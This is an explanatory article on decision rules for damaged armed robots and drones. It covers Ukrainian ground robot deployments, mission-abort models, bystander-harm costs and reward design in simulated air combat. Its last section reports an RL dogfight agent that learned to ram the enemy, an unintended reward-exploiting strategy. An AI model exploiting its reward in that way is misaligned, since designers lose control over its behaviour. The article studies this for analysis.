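# When a damaged military machine should fight on, withdraw or shut down

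## What can happen to a damaged armed machine, and who decides

Armed forces now send uncrewed ground robots, aerial drones and boats into places where the enemy will probably damage them. A damaged machine may still be able to fight, or only to move, or to do neither, and someone has to decide whether it carries on, turns back, shuts down or destroys itself. In a crewed vehicle, the crew decide, and they give great weight to their own survival. Without a crew, the decision depends on the value of the task, the cost of the machine, whether it can still tell a soldier from a civilian, and whether it can still receive orders. A person remotely controls the movement and fire of most armed ground robots in use in 2026.

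### The 45-day deployment

The Droid TW 12.7 is a tracked robot that the Ukrainian company DevDroid builds around a 12.7 mm Browning machine gun. In the summer of 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps sent one to a contested road junction in place of infantry and, according to the corps, held the line there for 45 days without losing a soldier. A corps spokesperson said in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) that aerial drones watched the approaches and that, when they found a threat, an operator about 10 km away fired the gun.

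The robot regularly left its position during the 45 days. Its commander, Mykola Zinkevych (call sign "Makar"), runs NC13, a company of armed ground robots. Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks* relays an interview with the manufacturer in which he said the robot drove forward each day and went back under cover each evening. LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks* reports that it also left every two days for ammunition and maintenance, which a team carried out more than two miles behind the front. Both accounts could be true if the robot spent its nights close by and made the longer trip every second day, but that is a guess.

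According to LBC, Zinkevych also said that the robot "was never hit" and that Russian forces never realised a robot was there. If he is right, the deployment is an example of planned withdrawal, in which the Droid went back on schedule, before anything broke, and then returned. The 45 days offer no evidence of how a Droid fights after a hit.

The account also comes from the unit itself. ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025), the Ukrainian military's announcement of the feat, relies on a video that the corps released, and Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, presents the feat as something that army officials "claim". Details also differ between accounts. Khomenko, in *Ukraine’s Gun-Wielding Robot Holds Frontline Solo for Over a Month*, reported that Russian troops tried several times to destroy the robot and failed, which is hard to reconcile with the claim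 that they never detected it.

Reports also disagree on the control range. Washington Technology gives 10 km, while LBC says a soldier can steer the robot from up to 15 miles (24 km) away. *Droid TW-12.7*, from the Ukrainian state arms exporter Spetstechnoexport, lists a radius of 5 km from the control station and a separate operational range of 25 km. LBC seems to have mistaken the operational range for the control radius. The 10 km figure is easier to explain, because the basic model uses a radio link and buyers can add a mesh network, mobile data or a satellite connection, any of which could extend the control range.

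A better example of a machine continuing despite damage comes from a supply run. Khomenko relays a report that a Ukrainian robot of another type, the Ravlyk, came under artillery fire and took three hits from first-person-view (FPV) drones, small attack drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Backup systems kept it going and it finished its delivery, which did not require it to aim a weapon.

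### How much armed forces use ground robots, and for what

Armed robots still do a very small part of the work of Ukraine's ground robot fleet. The fleet completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Defence Ministry figures in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The vast majority were supply runs. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reported only "dozens" of assault missions, in which the robot carries a remotely operated turret, by early September, when the year's total for all missions had already passed 111,000. That count would not include defensive stands like the Droid's or a reported assault by 28 robots near Lyman, which the Ukrainian command had not confirmed by 6 November, according to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026).

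These totals are a poor measure of damage. Units log each successful mission in a military software system and earn points for equipment, so a mission that ended with the robot on fire is presumably not counted. Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026) reports that Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 4,073 Russian ground robots that its drone units had destroyed or disabled between January and 23 November 2026, and that its specialists checked each strike on video. In TASS's *Battlegroup North eliminates over 60 Ukrainian ground robotic systems near Kharkov*, a Russian drone commander claimed that a single division had destroyed more than 60 Ukrainian robots in November, but that figure has no comparable check behind it. Damage is plainly common, but neither count separates wrecked robots from those that could still have returned, so it is unclear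 how often anyone has a choice about what a damaged robot does next.

Nearly all of this concerns remote control. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human action once activated, and journalists and databases often confuse the two. For example, the incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front* (2026), whose AI-generated summary describes "the AI system" as directly engaging the enemy, although a person pulled the trigger. The confusion is understandable because the Droid can handle rough terrain automatically, and Spetstechnoexport advertises "AI-assisted automatic targeting" beside manual aiming. The specification doesn't make clear whether that software chooses a target or only keeps the gun on one the operator has chosen. Only the first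 would make the Droid an autonomous weapon system. Ukrainian forces are unwilling to automate target selection, according to TechRadar's *'Not 300 but almost'* (2026), because malfunctions could kill civilians or their own troops.

Autonomous driving is further along than autonomous firing. RBC-Ukraine's *Украина первой в мире вывела на фронт робота под управлением ИИ* (2026) describes how a Ukrainian regiment sent a ground robot nearly 20 km through a combat area in late 2026 with no operator at the controls. Soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser sensor and built a 3D model of it. So a robot may be able to drive itself home but still need a person for every shot.

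### What damage takes away

Sorting damage by the ability it removes is a more useful guide to what a robot should do next than a list of broken parts. A splinter that has no effect on one machine can leave another unable to identify the person in front of it.

Loss of *movement* is the easiest to see. Antena 3's *O femeie cu batic, pe bicicletă, a salvat misiunea unor roboți militari* (October 2026) reported that a mine immobilised a Ukrainian robot in the Sumy region and its operators sent a second robot to tow it out. Mud can also immobilise an intact machine. An armed robot that cannot move may still be able to shoot, but the enemy can approach it from whichever side it covers worst.

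*Sensing* is how the machine gathers raw information. A ground robot's operator sees through a low-mounted camera, according to Defence24. The Droid also has a thermal imager that helps with aiming, according to dev.ua's *The Droid TW 12.7 robotic complex was the first in Ukraine*. A drone overhead can partly replace a lost view.

*Target identification* can fail while sensing still works. A thermal picture may show a warm human shape at 400 metres without showing a uniform, a rifle or raised hands. The operator of a remote-controlled weapon identifies targets from the picture, so anything that blurs or delays it makes identification less reliable. In an autonomous weapon system, software identifies targets, and a cracked lens may give the software images unlike any its designers tested. The law of armed conflict limits what anyone may fire at when identification is impaired.

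*Weapon control* means that the gun points where the operator or software directs it, fires on command and stops on command. A trigger circuit fault that keeps the gun firing is worse than one that prevents it from firing. The Droid's gun has a range of about 1 km, and if a blast knocks its mount one degree out of line, rounds fired at that distance will be about 17 metres off to one side.

*Communication* is the link between machine and operator, and the usual term for losing it is "lost link". According to Focus' *Без жодного піхотинця* (2026), the Ukrainian Defence Ministry defines a typical system as a robotic platform, a ground control station, a signal relay and communications equipment, so a hit on the relay can cut off an undamaged robot. A remote-controlled weapon that loses its link cannot fire, because it needs the operator's command, while an autonomous weapon system can keep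 fighting even though its operator can no longer order it to stop.

The least visible loss is the *ability to measure damage*. Machines monitor their own condition through sensors on motors, batteries, joints and circuits, and those sensors break as well. If a sensor stops reporting, the missing data is at least noticeable. But a broken sensor that still reports a healthy motor will mislead the operator, or the robot's own software, about everything else on this list.

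These losses compound. A robot with a damaged radio and working tracks can drive home only if it can navigate without its operator, and for that it needs its cameras. Running out of supplies has much the same effect as damage. A flat battery takes away every ability at once, and the corps spokesperson in Washington Technology complained that there is never enough battery charge.

### Five choices

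Once damage has occurred, five courses remain in principle.

| Choice | What the machine does | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Carries on with the original task | Every ability the task needs |
| Continue with a reduced task | Does less, for example watching without firing or covering one road instead of two | The abilities the smaller task needs |
| Withdraw | Goes back to cover or repair | Movement, plus either a link or self-driving |
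| Shut down in place | Stops and makes its weapon safe | Enough weapon control to lock the gun |
| Self-destruct | Sets off a charge it carries | The charge, its trigger, and some knowledge of who is nearby |

Withdrawing and shutting down are both forms of mission abort, which means ending the task early to bring the machine back or make it safe. Engineers can calculate when aborting is worthwhile by comparing the loss from an unfinished task with the loss of the machine.

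Damage often rules out some options before anyone can choose between them. A robot that has lost its tracks can withdraw only if something tows it. Shutting down is easy, but the enemy may then capture the robot and its heavy machine gun if they reach it first. Zinkevych's company uses other robots to retrieve disabled ones and will not send a person. UA.News' *Ukrainian troops evacuated a damaged ground robot using another ROV* reports that another Ukrainian unit did send a soldier forward with a larger recovery robot, under cover of jamming and interceptor drones.

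Operators can also blow up a machine as part of an attack, whether or not it is damaged. Defence24, citing the 3rd Army Corps, reports that operators near Lyman in September 2026 used robots to fire grenade launchers at Russian positions and then detonated the robots inside the fortifications. Those machines were expendable, meaning that they were built and priced so that a commander could accept losing them. (The US military's word "attritable" is close in meaning.) It is less clear whether a Droid is expendable. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* gives DevDroid's price as $26,000 to $29,000, which is little for a weapon that replaces an infantry position but a lot for a unit that has only a few.

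### Who decides, and when

A person can make the choice at three points, the earliest of which is during design. Engineers and the officials who buy from them decide whether the robot has a second radio, whether it carries a demolition charge, and whether it stops, waits or drives back the way it came when the link drops. They decide months ahead, for battles they have to imagine. When engineers train the software with rewards instead of writing its rules, they control the robot's behavior less directly and can get it wrong without noticing.

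Commanders make the next set of decisions when they plan a mission. Examples are the Droid's evening withdrawals, its two-day service cycle, and the plan to blow up the robots near Lyman. A commander knows the ground, the enemy and the value of the task far better than a designer can, but only as they are before the shooting starts.

During the fight, the operator decides, usually with others. When a robot carrying a wounded soldier got stuck near Kharkiv, an operator and a navigator worked under a squad leader, and the team brought in a second robot to pull the first one free, according to UA.News' *In the Kharkiv region, two ground robots helped evacuate a wounded soldier*. The evacuation took more than six hours. People on the spot have the best information, provided that the link holds and the robot reports its own state accurately. If the link fails, the operator can no longer decide,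 and the machine does whatever its designers and planners arranged. With an autonomous weapon system, designers and planners make most of the decisions from the outset, unless someone keeps the means to send a stop order, meaning any authorised command to cease fire, withdraw or shut down. When a machine is said to have decided to fight on, a person usually made that decision earlier or neglected to make it.

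### The crossing

In an imaginary case, a remote-controlled ground robot, much like the Droid, has orders to cover a river crossing while infantry withdraw over it. An explosion has damaged one track, so the robot can crawl but turns badly. One of its two cameras is dead, but its gun works. The radio link drops out for seconds at a time.

If the robot continues, the infantry keep their cover. But the operator now sees only part of the approach, through a picture that freezes, and some of the figures moving near the water are the soldiers the robot is there to protect. A reduced task might help. The operator could fire only into the sector that the working camera covers, and only while the picture is live, or use the view from a drone overhead. Withdrawal removes the infantry's cover when they need it most, and if the track gives way halfway across, the robot blocks the crossing for everyone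 behind it. Shutting down removes the risk of a wild shot but leaves a working machine gun for the enemy to collect. Self-destruction denies them the gun but causes an explosion close to friendly troops.

By now the operator no longer controls some of this. If the radio fails permanently, the robot will stop, wait or drive away according to a setting that an engineer chose or the commander changed before the mission. The best choice also changes by the minute. While soldiers are still on the far bank, a few more minutes of covering fire may be worth far more than the robot. Once the last soldier has crossed, those extra minutes are worth very little, even though the robot's condition has not changed.

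## Calculating whether to continue or turn back

The operator at the river crossing has to weigh finishing the task against saving the robot, without knowing how badly the explosion damaged it. Reliability engineers call this the mission abort problem. They usually assign one loss value to an unfinished task and another to a lost machine, estimate the chance of each outcome under each course of action, and choose the course with the lowest expected loss. Levitin, Xing and Dai (2024), in *A new self-adaptive mission aborting policy*, trace the research back to the 1970s, when engineers planned aborts for the Apollo missions, but they date serious interest among reliability engineers to around 2018. The usual example is now a drone on a civilian mission. All the results below come from calculation or simulation, not from fielded armed robots.

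### Reading an unreliable warning light

The calculation needs an estimate of damage, but software can rarely measure a cracked gearbox or a failing motor directly, so it has to infer the fault from how the machine moves. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (Sun, Hu and Ye, 2025) describes a fixed-wing drone whose alarm system compares actual with intended motion on five measures: speed along each of three axes, pitch rate and yaw rate. On a healthy drone, all five differences stay close to zero. A statistical model fitted to data from healthy and defective drones converts the differences into a probability of a defect. A warning light shows red if that probability is above 50% and green if it is below.

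The light shows red 26.3% of the time on a healthy drone and 89.9% of the time on a defective one, so a single red light is weak evidence of a defect. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 drones in the air are defective. About 90 of those will show red, but so will about 237 of the 900 healthy ones, so only 28% of the drones showing red are defective. A second red light in a row raises the probability to 56%, and a third raises it to 82%. Each red multiplies the odds of a defect by about 3.4, which is 89.9 divided by 26.3. A green light is stronger evidence than a red one because it divides the odds by about 7. One green after three reds would lower the probability to 38%.

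These figures hold only if the drone's condition does not change between readings. But in the full model of Sun and colleagues, a healthy drone can become defective from one minute to the next. The model also treats the drone's survival so far as evidence that it is healthy, because a defective drone is more likely to have failed by now.

The method is less reliable for battle damage than for a worn part. The calculation treats each reading as independent evidence, but a blast that bends a sensor mount could turn the light red every minute for the same reason, so three red readings would tell the operator little more than one. The calculation also assumes the error rates of a working alarm system. If the light jams on green, three readings lower the estimated probability of a defect from 10% to 0.03%, regardless of the machine's condition.

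### A simple rule

A basic version of the decision needs only two probabilities and two costs. The probability p_c is the chance of losing the machine if it continues to the end of the task and then comes home, and p_a is the chance of losing it if it aborts and heads back now. The mission cost, C_m, is the loss counted for an unfinished task, and the system cost, C_s, is the loss counted for the destruction of the machine.

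If the machine continues and does not survive, both losses occur, so the expected cost of continuing is (C_m + C_s)p_c. If it aborts, the task fails for certain and the machine may still not make it back, so the expected cost of aborting is C_m + C_s p_a. Sun and colleagues use both expressions in their model. Continuing is cheaper when

C_m(1 − p_c) > C_s(p_c − p_a)

The left side is the value of the task multiplied by the chance of completing it, and the right side is the value of the machine multiplied by the added risk of staying.

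The table applies the rule to three imaginary robots. All the numbers are illustrative, and C_m is 100 for each robot. Each cell on the right lists the expected cost of continuing, the expected cost of aborting, and the choice with the lower expected cost.

| Robot | p_c | p_a | If C_s = 100 | If C_s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly damaged | 0.3 | 0.1 | 60 or 110: continue | 33 or 101: continue |
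| Badly damaged, with a fairly safe way back | 0.7 | 0.2 | 140 or 120: abort | 77 or 102: continue |
| Nearly cut off | 0.9 | 0.85 | 180 or 185: continue | 99 or 108.5: continue |

When the robot is worth as much as the task, the lightly damaged one should continue and the badly damaged one should turn back. The robot that is nearly cut off should continue even though it will probably not survive, because returning is almost as dangerous and gives it no chance of completing the task.

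If C_s is cut to a tenth, the badly damaged robot should continue, even though its condition and the enemy are unchanged. The switch happens when C_s falls below 60. A commander may have good reasons to set C_s low, such as the robot being expendable or taking a soldier's place, but that choice largely determines whether damaged robots turn back.

Some of these answers are much less sensitive to estimation errors than others. For the lightly damaged robot, p_c could rise to 0.5 and continuing would still be better. For the nearly cut-off robot, continuing is better by only 5 on a total of 180. If its chance of loss on the way home were 79% instead of 85%, turning back would have the lower total, and it is unlikely that anyone could estimate the danger of a road under fire to within six percentage points. The Ukrainian damage counts are little help because they do not separate wrecked robots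 from those that could have driven back.

The rule also explains why the best choice at the crossing can change within minutes. With the badly damaged robot's probabilities, staying makes sense as long as the rest of the task is worth more than about 1.7 times the robot. It is worth well over that while soldiers are still on the far bank, but falls below it soon after the last one has crossed.

Sun and colleagues count both C_m and C_s if the drone completes its inspection and then crashes on the way home. This suits an inspection drone better than an armed robot. A robot providing covering fire has completed its task once the infantry are across, so only C_s should apply if it breaks down afterwards. If q is the chance of losing the robot before the task is complete, the left side of the rule becomes C_m(1 − q). Since q is smaller than p_c, this strengthens the case for staying.

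### From red lights to a decision

The warning light changes the estimated probability of a defect, and therefore p_c and p_a, the chances that the robot is destroyed if it continues or turns back. Suppose a healthy robot has a 10% chance of destruction if it continues and 5% if it turns back, and a defect raises these chances to 80% and 30%. The operator does not know whether the robot has a defect, so p_c and p_a are each an average of the healthy and defective values, weighted by the probability of a defect. If losing the robot is as bad as failing the mission, the rule favors turning back once that probability passes 74%.

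If the initial probability of a defect is 10%, two red lights in a row would raise it to 56% and the robot would stay. A third would raise it to 82% and the robot would turn back. If C_s is a tenth of C_m, no number of red lights would make the robot turn back. Even if it were certainly defective, its 20% chance of completing the task would outweigh the extra risk to a robot worth so little.

This rule compares only leaving now with staying until the end. An operator can also stay for one more minute and check the light again, so continuing has a lower expected loss than the rule estimates. The rule is therefore correct when it favors continuing, provided the probabilities are accurate, but waiting may still be better when it favors aborting.

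Sun and colleagues include waiting as an option in their full model. The machine is healthy, defective or failed. A failure is obvious, but the software has to use the lights to estimate the probability that a working machine is defective. The calculation begins at the last minute of the mission, where the expected costs are easy to work out for any such probability. One minute earlier, the cost of waiting is the expected cost of a failure during that minute plus the average cost of the best action after the next light, red or green. The software compares this with the cost of aborting, chooses the option with the lower cost, and repeats the comparison for the minute before. When it reaches the start of the mission, it has a policy that gives the best action for each minute and each probability of a defect. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

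The calculation is difficult because a defect may get more dangerous with age. A motor that has been overheating for an hour is probably closer to failure than one that started a minute ago, and a single probability of a defect does not capture the difference. Sun and colleagues approximate the effect of age by splitting the defective state into a chain of hidden stages. They prove that the resulting decisions converge on the best possible ones as the stages become finer.

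### When aborting stops making sense

The best policy changes during a mission. It is simplest when the risk of failure depends only on whether the machine has a defect, not on how long it has had one.

Early in the mission, the machine should abort if the probability of a defect is above a single threshold and continue otherwise.

In the middle of the mission, aborting may be best only when the estimated probability of a defect falls within a band, rather than whenever it exceeds a single threshold. Below the band, the machine is probably healthy. Above it, a defect is so likely that the machine would probably fail on the way home as well, so it might as well try to finish. The top of the band is below 100%, so even a machine known to be defective should continue, for the same reason as the nearly cut-off robot. Sun and colleagues point out that many existing rules get this wrong by sending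 the machine home as soon as they confirm a defect. If the machine could reach safety instantly, one threshold would be enough. The band can also be empty, in which case aborting at that stage is never worthwhile.

Late in the mission, the machine should never abort, whatever the light shows. Finishing the short remaining task adds little danger, while turning back abandons a mission that is almost complete.

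The result that a machine should never abort late in its mission depends on three assumptions that suit an aircraft flying out from its base. The risk of failure must not fall as a defect ages, the trip home must not get shorter as the mission goes on, and turning back must not itself change the risk of failure. An armed ground robot could break all three. If it has been hit and has not caught fire within ten minutes, it may be safer than it was in the first minute, and Sun and colleagues note that they cannot guarantee a late stage without aborts if the risk falls as a defect ages. The trip home gets shorter if the patrol route loops back towards base. The robot may also be easier to hit if it leaves cover to withdraw than if it stays put. "Never abort late" is a reasonable starting point for a robot near the end of its task, but an engineer would be unwise to hard-code it.

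### The simulated inspection flight

Sun and colleagues tested the model on a simulated civilian drone that inspects power lines in the mountains. It flies 8 km out in 25 minutes and inspects for 135, for a total of 160 minutes, with a light and a decision every minute. Turning back takes at most 25 minutes. Failing the mission costs 2,000, and so does losing the drone. The table shows the results of 10,000 simulated flights under each rule.

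| Rule | Average cost | Missions completed | Drones lost | Average cost with mixed defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1013 | 68.1% | 18.8% | 1116 |
| Abort after enough red lights within a set period | 1063 | 66.8% | 19.8% | 1293 |
| Abort when the predicted remaining life is too short | 1090 | 66.2% | 20.7% | 1249 |
| Ignore the age of the defect | 1063 | 66.6% | 19.8% | 1295 |
| Ignore the age of the defect, but model its onset in detail | 1061 | 67.0% | 20.1% | 1295 |

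The full model completed slightly more missions and lost slightly fewer drones. In the remaining 13% or so of its flights, the drone turned back and got home. The rival rules cost 5% to 8% more, so the full model's gain is modest given how much mathematics it requires. The last column comes from a separate set of runs in which some defects led to failure quickly and others slowly. In those runs, the rivals cost 12% to 16% more. These runs are perhaps a better guide to combat damage, since a hit may start a fire or only cause a slow leak.

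Sun and colleagues deliberately set failure rates above realistic levels, so 18.8% is not a real loss rate. At realistic rates, most flights would have ended without incident, and the rules' results would have been hard to distinguish.

They also varied the mission cost. When they set it at 500, a quarter of the drone's value, the full model's average cost was 494. Cancelling the flight before take-off would have cost 500, so flying was barely worthwhile under the full model. All four rival rules did worse than cancelling, so a drone following any of them should have stayed on the ground.

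The warning light's accuracy had surprisingly little effect on the cost. Raising the rate of false red lights from 5% to 30% increased the cost by about 2%, and the same rise in the rate of missed defects increased it by about 1.5%. The errors probably average out over 160 readings. But in each of these runs the software knew the true error rates, which an operator would not know just after the robot was hit.

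Sun and colleagues' purpose-built algorithm took just under 6 hours on average to compute the policy, compared with 63 hours for a standard one. The drone can then look up the answer in real time. The costs used to compute the policy are therefore fixed before take-off. If a commander learns during the mission that the task matters more than expected, the policy is out of date unless planners prepared another one for the new value.

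Planners can include changes they foresee in the model. In one version, the drone carries out three tasks in a row with mission costs of 500, 300 and 200, so each completed task leaves less to lose by turning back. A planner could model the river crossing the same way, with one task for each group of soldiers.

### Counting hits

A unit with no data on how defects develop in its robots can use a cruder method and count *shocks*, meaning outside events that may destroy the machine, such as a hit or a burst of electromagnetic interference. In *Optimal Mission Abort Policy for Systems Operating in a Random Environment* (2018), the reliability researchers Gregory Levitin and Maxim Finkelstein studied an early form of this method, in which the machine aborts its mission at the m-th shock. Lowering m saves more machines but completes fewer missions. Later versions add a time limit, after which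 shocks no longer trigger an abort because so little of the mission remains.

The number of attacks a machine should take before aborting depends heavily on what the machine is worth. *Optimal mission abort policy for the heterogeneous two-component system* (Levitin and Finkelstein, 2026) gives the example of a 100-hour computing job that runs on two cloud servers while hackers attack both. One server is enough to complete the job. Each has a 70% chance of surviving its first attack and a 60% chance of surviving its second, and the odds worsen with each further attack. If the loss from corrupted data on a server is at most a tenth of the loss from failing the job, the best policy is never to abort. If it is two or three tenths, the server should abort at the second attack. Above that, it should abort at the first, but even at nine tenths, only if that attack comes within the first 26 hours.

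Levitin and Finkelstein mainly study cases where only one machine can retreat at a time. They describe two cargo drones that share one control station and need a technician to guide them down. A ground robot unit with one recovery vehicle has much the same problem. In their calculations, when losing one machine costs more, the best policy brings that machine back sooner and lets the other take more risk to save the mission. So the right choice for a damaged robot depends partly on whether another robot is still working nearby.

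The weakness of counting shocks is that it treats them all alike. The Ravlyk supply robot finished its delivery after three drone hits, which a rule of turning back after the second hit would have prevented. Sun and colleagues similarly object that shocks are hard to define in practice and that their size often matters.

A fixed count also doesn't account for how fast the shocks arrive. Two hits within two minutes suggest that the enemy has found the robot, whereas hits two hours apart may be bad luck. Levitin and colleagues therefore base the decision on the time between shocks. The machine aborts if the first shock comes early. Otherwise it continues, but aborts if another shock follows too soon. The later the first shock arrives, the sooner the next can follow without triggering an abort.

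They tried this on a simulated delivery drone with a 10-minute flight and an unknown rate of one to seven shocks an hour. They required the drone to have at least a 90% chance of survival at the worst rate. The drone then completed 85.1% of missions on average with the best fixed count and 86.5% with the new rule. The improvement is small, and the rule still assumes that the shock rate stays constant during the flight, whereas an enemy who has found a robot will probably shoot at it more.

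The required chance of survival made much more difference than the choice of rule. Raising it from 87% to 91% cut the share of missions completed from 93% to 82%. Levitin and colleagues discard every policy that fails the survival requirement and choose the one that completes the most missions from the rest. They do not assign a value to the drone.

These models all assume that the machine detects every shock and reports no false ones. *Optimal mission aborting under imperfect shock detection* (Luo, Xing and Levitin, 2025) drops that assumption and models a surveillance drone whose detector can make both errors. A weakened drone may then continue its mission because shocks were missed, or a sound one may turn back because of false reports.

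One remedy for unreliable shock detectors is to fit several and count a shock only when enough of them agree, as *Optimizing Mission Abort Policy with Threshold Voting of Imperfect Shock Detectors* (Levitin and Xing, 2026) proposes. For example, suppose each of three detectors catches 90% of real shocks and has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given minute. If two must agree, the group catches 97% of real shocks and the chance of a false alarm drops below 1%. These figures assume that the detectors fail independently, but one explosion could disable all three. An inspection could catch errors that voting misses, and *Optimal inspection timing in missions with expected profit-based abort policy* (Levitin and Xing, 2026) studies when to carry one out. Inspections are easier to arrange for a robot that returns to cover every evening than for one under fire.

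### Putting a price on bystanders

So far the calculation has counted only two losses, the task and the machine. An armed robot with damaged sensors can also shoot the wrong person, and nothing in the rule reflects that. The obvious repair is to add a cost for expected harm to bystanders. Call it H_c if the robot continues and H_a if it aborts. Continuing is then cheaper when

C_m(1 − p_c) > C_s(p_c − p_a) + (H_c − H_a)

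In the earlier example of the nearly cut-off robot, with C_m and C_s both at 100, continuing cost 180 and aborting cost 185. Now suppose that the robot's damaged camera creates a 10% chance of shooting a bystander if it continues and no such chance if it retreats with its gun locked, and that someone has put the cost of that harm at 100. Continuing now costs 190, so the robot should turn back. Aborting can also endanger people, for example if a failing drone comes down on a village, so the risk depends on where the machine aborts. Mission abort models can account for some of this. For example, *Optimal aborting and performance policy in resource constrained missions* (Luo, Xing and Levitin, 2026) lets the cost of a system failure depend on the phase of the mission.

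Including the harm is better than leaving it out, but the method goes wrong when the task is important enough. If C_m is raised to 1,000, the nearly cut-off robot faces a cost of 1,000 for continuing and 1,085 for aborting. By this method it should keep firing, although the danger to the bystander has not changed. The result for the lightly damaged robot is more troubling, because even with the original costs it should continue at a 49% chance of shooting a bystander. A commander chooses C_m, sometimes under great pressure to hold a position, and can always raise it until the calculation gives the desired answer.

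Increasing the penalty for harming a bystander only raises the benefit needed to outweigh it. If the penalty is infinite, the calculation can no longer rank the options, because every course, even driving home along a road, carries some small chance of killing someone and so has an infinite expected penalty. Training software with rewards has the same problem, because the designers must still choose how large a penalty to give for harm.

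Military law requires some weighing of civilian harm against military advantage. But it also prohibits certain acts, such as deliberately attacking civilians, and requires an attack to be suspended in certain circumstances. No mission is valuable enough to exempt a commander from these rules. In the calculation, a prohibition therefore has to work more like the survival requirement of Levitin and colleagues, which removes options before the rest are compared. The comparison is rough, because a 90% survival requirement accepts failure one time in ten, while a prohibition applies to every shot.

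The operator of the robot at the river therefore has to check whether it may fire before calculating whether it should stay. If the operator cannot tell soldiers from civilians in part of the approach, firing into that part may no longer be an option, whatever C_m is. The robot could still watch, cover the sector it can see, withdraw or shut down, and the operator can compare the losses from each. That comparison needs a new C_m, because a robot that may fire on only part of the approach protects the infantry less, so its remaining time at the crossing is worth less.

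## How training sets a machine's willingness to be destroyed

For the abort calculation, someone has to value both the task and the machine. Engineers who train combat software set these values in a reward function, the formula that scores the software's behaviour during practice. In reinforcement learning, the software, called an agent, tries actions in a simulated world and receives a numerical reward after each one. Over thousands of practice fights, training makes the agent more likely to choose actions that lead to a higher total reward.

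Training does not give the agent a separate instinct for survival. If the reward function has no penalty for losing the aircraft, the agent will learn to avoid a loss only when it would cut off rewards the agent could still earn. How much risk it takes depends on the reward designers set for a kill, the penalty they set for a loss, and how they score a fight that runs out of time. The examples below all involve simulated aircraft, so they do not show how fielded weapons behave.

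### A small example

Suppose that an attack has a 60% chance of destroying the enemy and, independently, a 50% chance of losing the agent's own aircraft. Destroying the enemy scores +1, losing the aircraft carries a penalty of L, and breaking off scores zero. The average score for attacking is then 0.6 − 0.5L, which is above zero when L is less than 1.2. With a penalty of 1, attacking scores +0.1 on average, so training pushes the agent towards attacking. If the penalty is raised to 2 and the aircraft, enemy and odds stay the same, the average falls to −0.4 and training pushes the agent towards breaking off.

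If a hit on the machine cuts its chance of a kill to 30% and raises its chance of being lost to 70%, the break-even penalty for loss drops from 1.2 to about 0.43. An agent trained with a penalty of 1 should therefore attack when intact and break off when damaged, without any special rule about damage. But it will learn to do so only if it can detect damage and has trained in that state.

How the designers score time matters just as much. Suppose they score only the result, with +1 for a win, −1 for a defeat and 0 for a draw, and count the loss of both aircraft as a draw. If the agent wins 30% of the time and loses 20%, attacking is again worth +0.1. Now suppose they count running out of time as a defeat. Breaking off then scores −1, and no attack can score worse, so the agent should attack however bad the odds are.

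### Two shooters from 2020

In 2020, the US military's research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which software from eight teams flew simulated F-16s in one-on-one gun fights. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's entry, which finished second. The entry also beat a human pilot, a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, by five fights to none.

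An aircraft in the trials lost health whenever it was inside a narrow cone in front of its opponent's nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away, and it lost health faster at closer range. The fight ended when either aircraft had no health left, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw. The Lockheed Martin entry combined three separately trained agents with a selector that chose between them ten times a second. Two of the three were an "aggressive shooter" and a "conservative shooter", and their reward functions had the same four terms:

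- a penalty that grows as the nose points further away from the enemy
- a reward for having the enemy in the firing cone
- a penalty for being in the enemy's firing cone
- a penalty for flying too low

(In the printed formula for the third term, two minus signs cancel, which would turn the penalty into a reward, but the text leaves no doubt that it is a penalty.)

The two shooters differ only in how the middle two terms depend on distance. For the conservative shooter, both terms have a weight of 3 at any range. For the aggressive shooter, both weights rise from 2 at long range to 4 at short range. The aggressive shooter therefore has more to gain and lose than the conservative one at short range, and its penalty for taking hits is lower only at longer ranges, where it also has less to gain.

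According to Pope and colleagues, the aggressive shooter sought the shots that did the most damage, even if taking them left it open to a counter-move. The conservative shooter held a position from which it could keep scoring, even if each hit was worth little. It also evaded harder, because a long-range hit counted against it as much as a close one.

A reward term for position had a clearer effect on risk. It gave the third agent a bonus for getting behind the enemy and a penalty for letting the enemy get behind it. Without this term, both shooters learned to attack from every side, including head on, where the enemy can fire back. Head-on and side shots were typical of the matches against the human pilot.

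Neither shooter was better against every opponent. The conservative shooter won an average of 28 fights in 100 against the team's most aggressive combined agents, while the aggressive shooter won 19. Each won about 22 against the most defensive ones.

### What a lost aircraft costs

A reward function can also leave out the agent's own loss. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight*, trained an agent to chase an enemy aircraft, lock on and fire its only missile. The agent earned 800 points for a missile hit. It lost 6 points for firing and 4 for each step it spent too high or too low. At every step, it also lost points in proportion to its distance from the enemy and to the angle between its flight path and the enemy. It earned nothing for destroying the enemy by ramming.

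The agent still learned to ram the enemy as well as to use the missile. The paper does not explain why, but the reward function may be the reason. The distance and angle terms favour flying straight at the enemy, and a collision that brings the enemy down ends both the fight and the penalties. At the outer edge of the lock range, the distance term subtracts 0.3 points a step, so ending a fight 1,000 steps early avoids a loss of 300 points from that term alone. A ram would presumably destroy the attacker too, but the scoring does not penalise that.

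The missile did earn more, and the final version hit with it in 100% of fights against enemies that flew straight or weaved and in 96.5% of fights against those that circled. But these enemies only flew set patterns, so the results are weak evidence of how the agent would behave against an enemy that shoots back.

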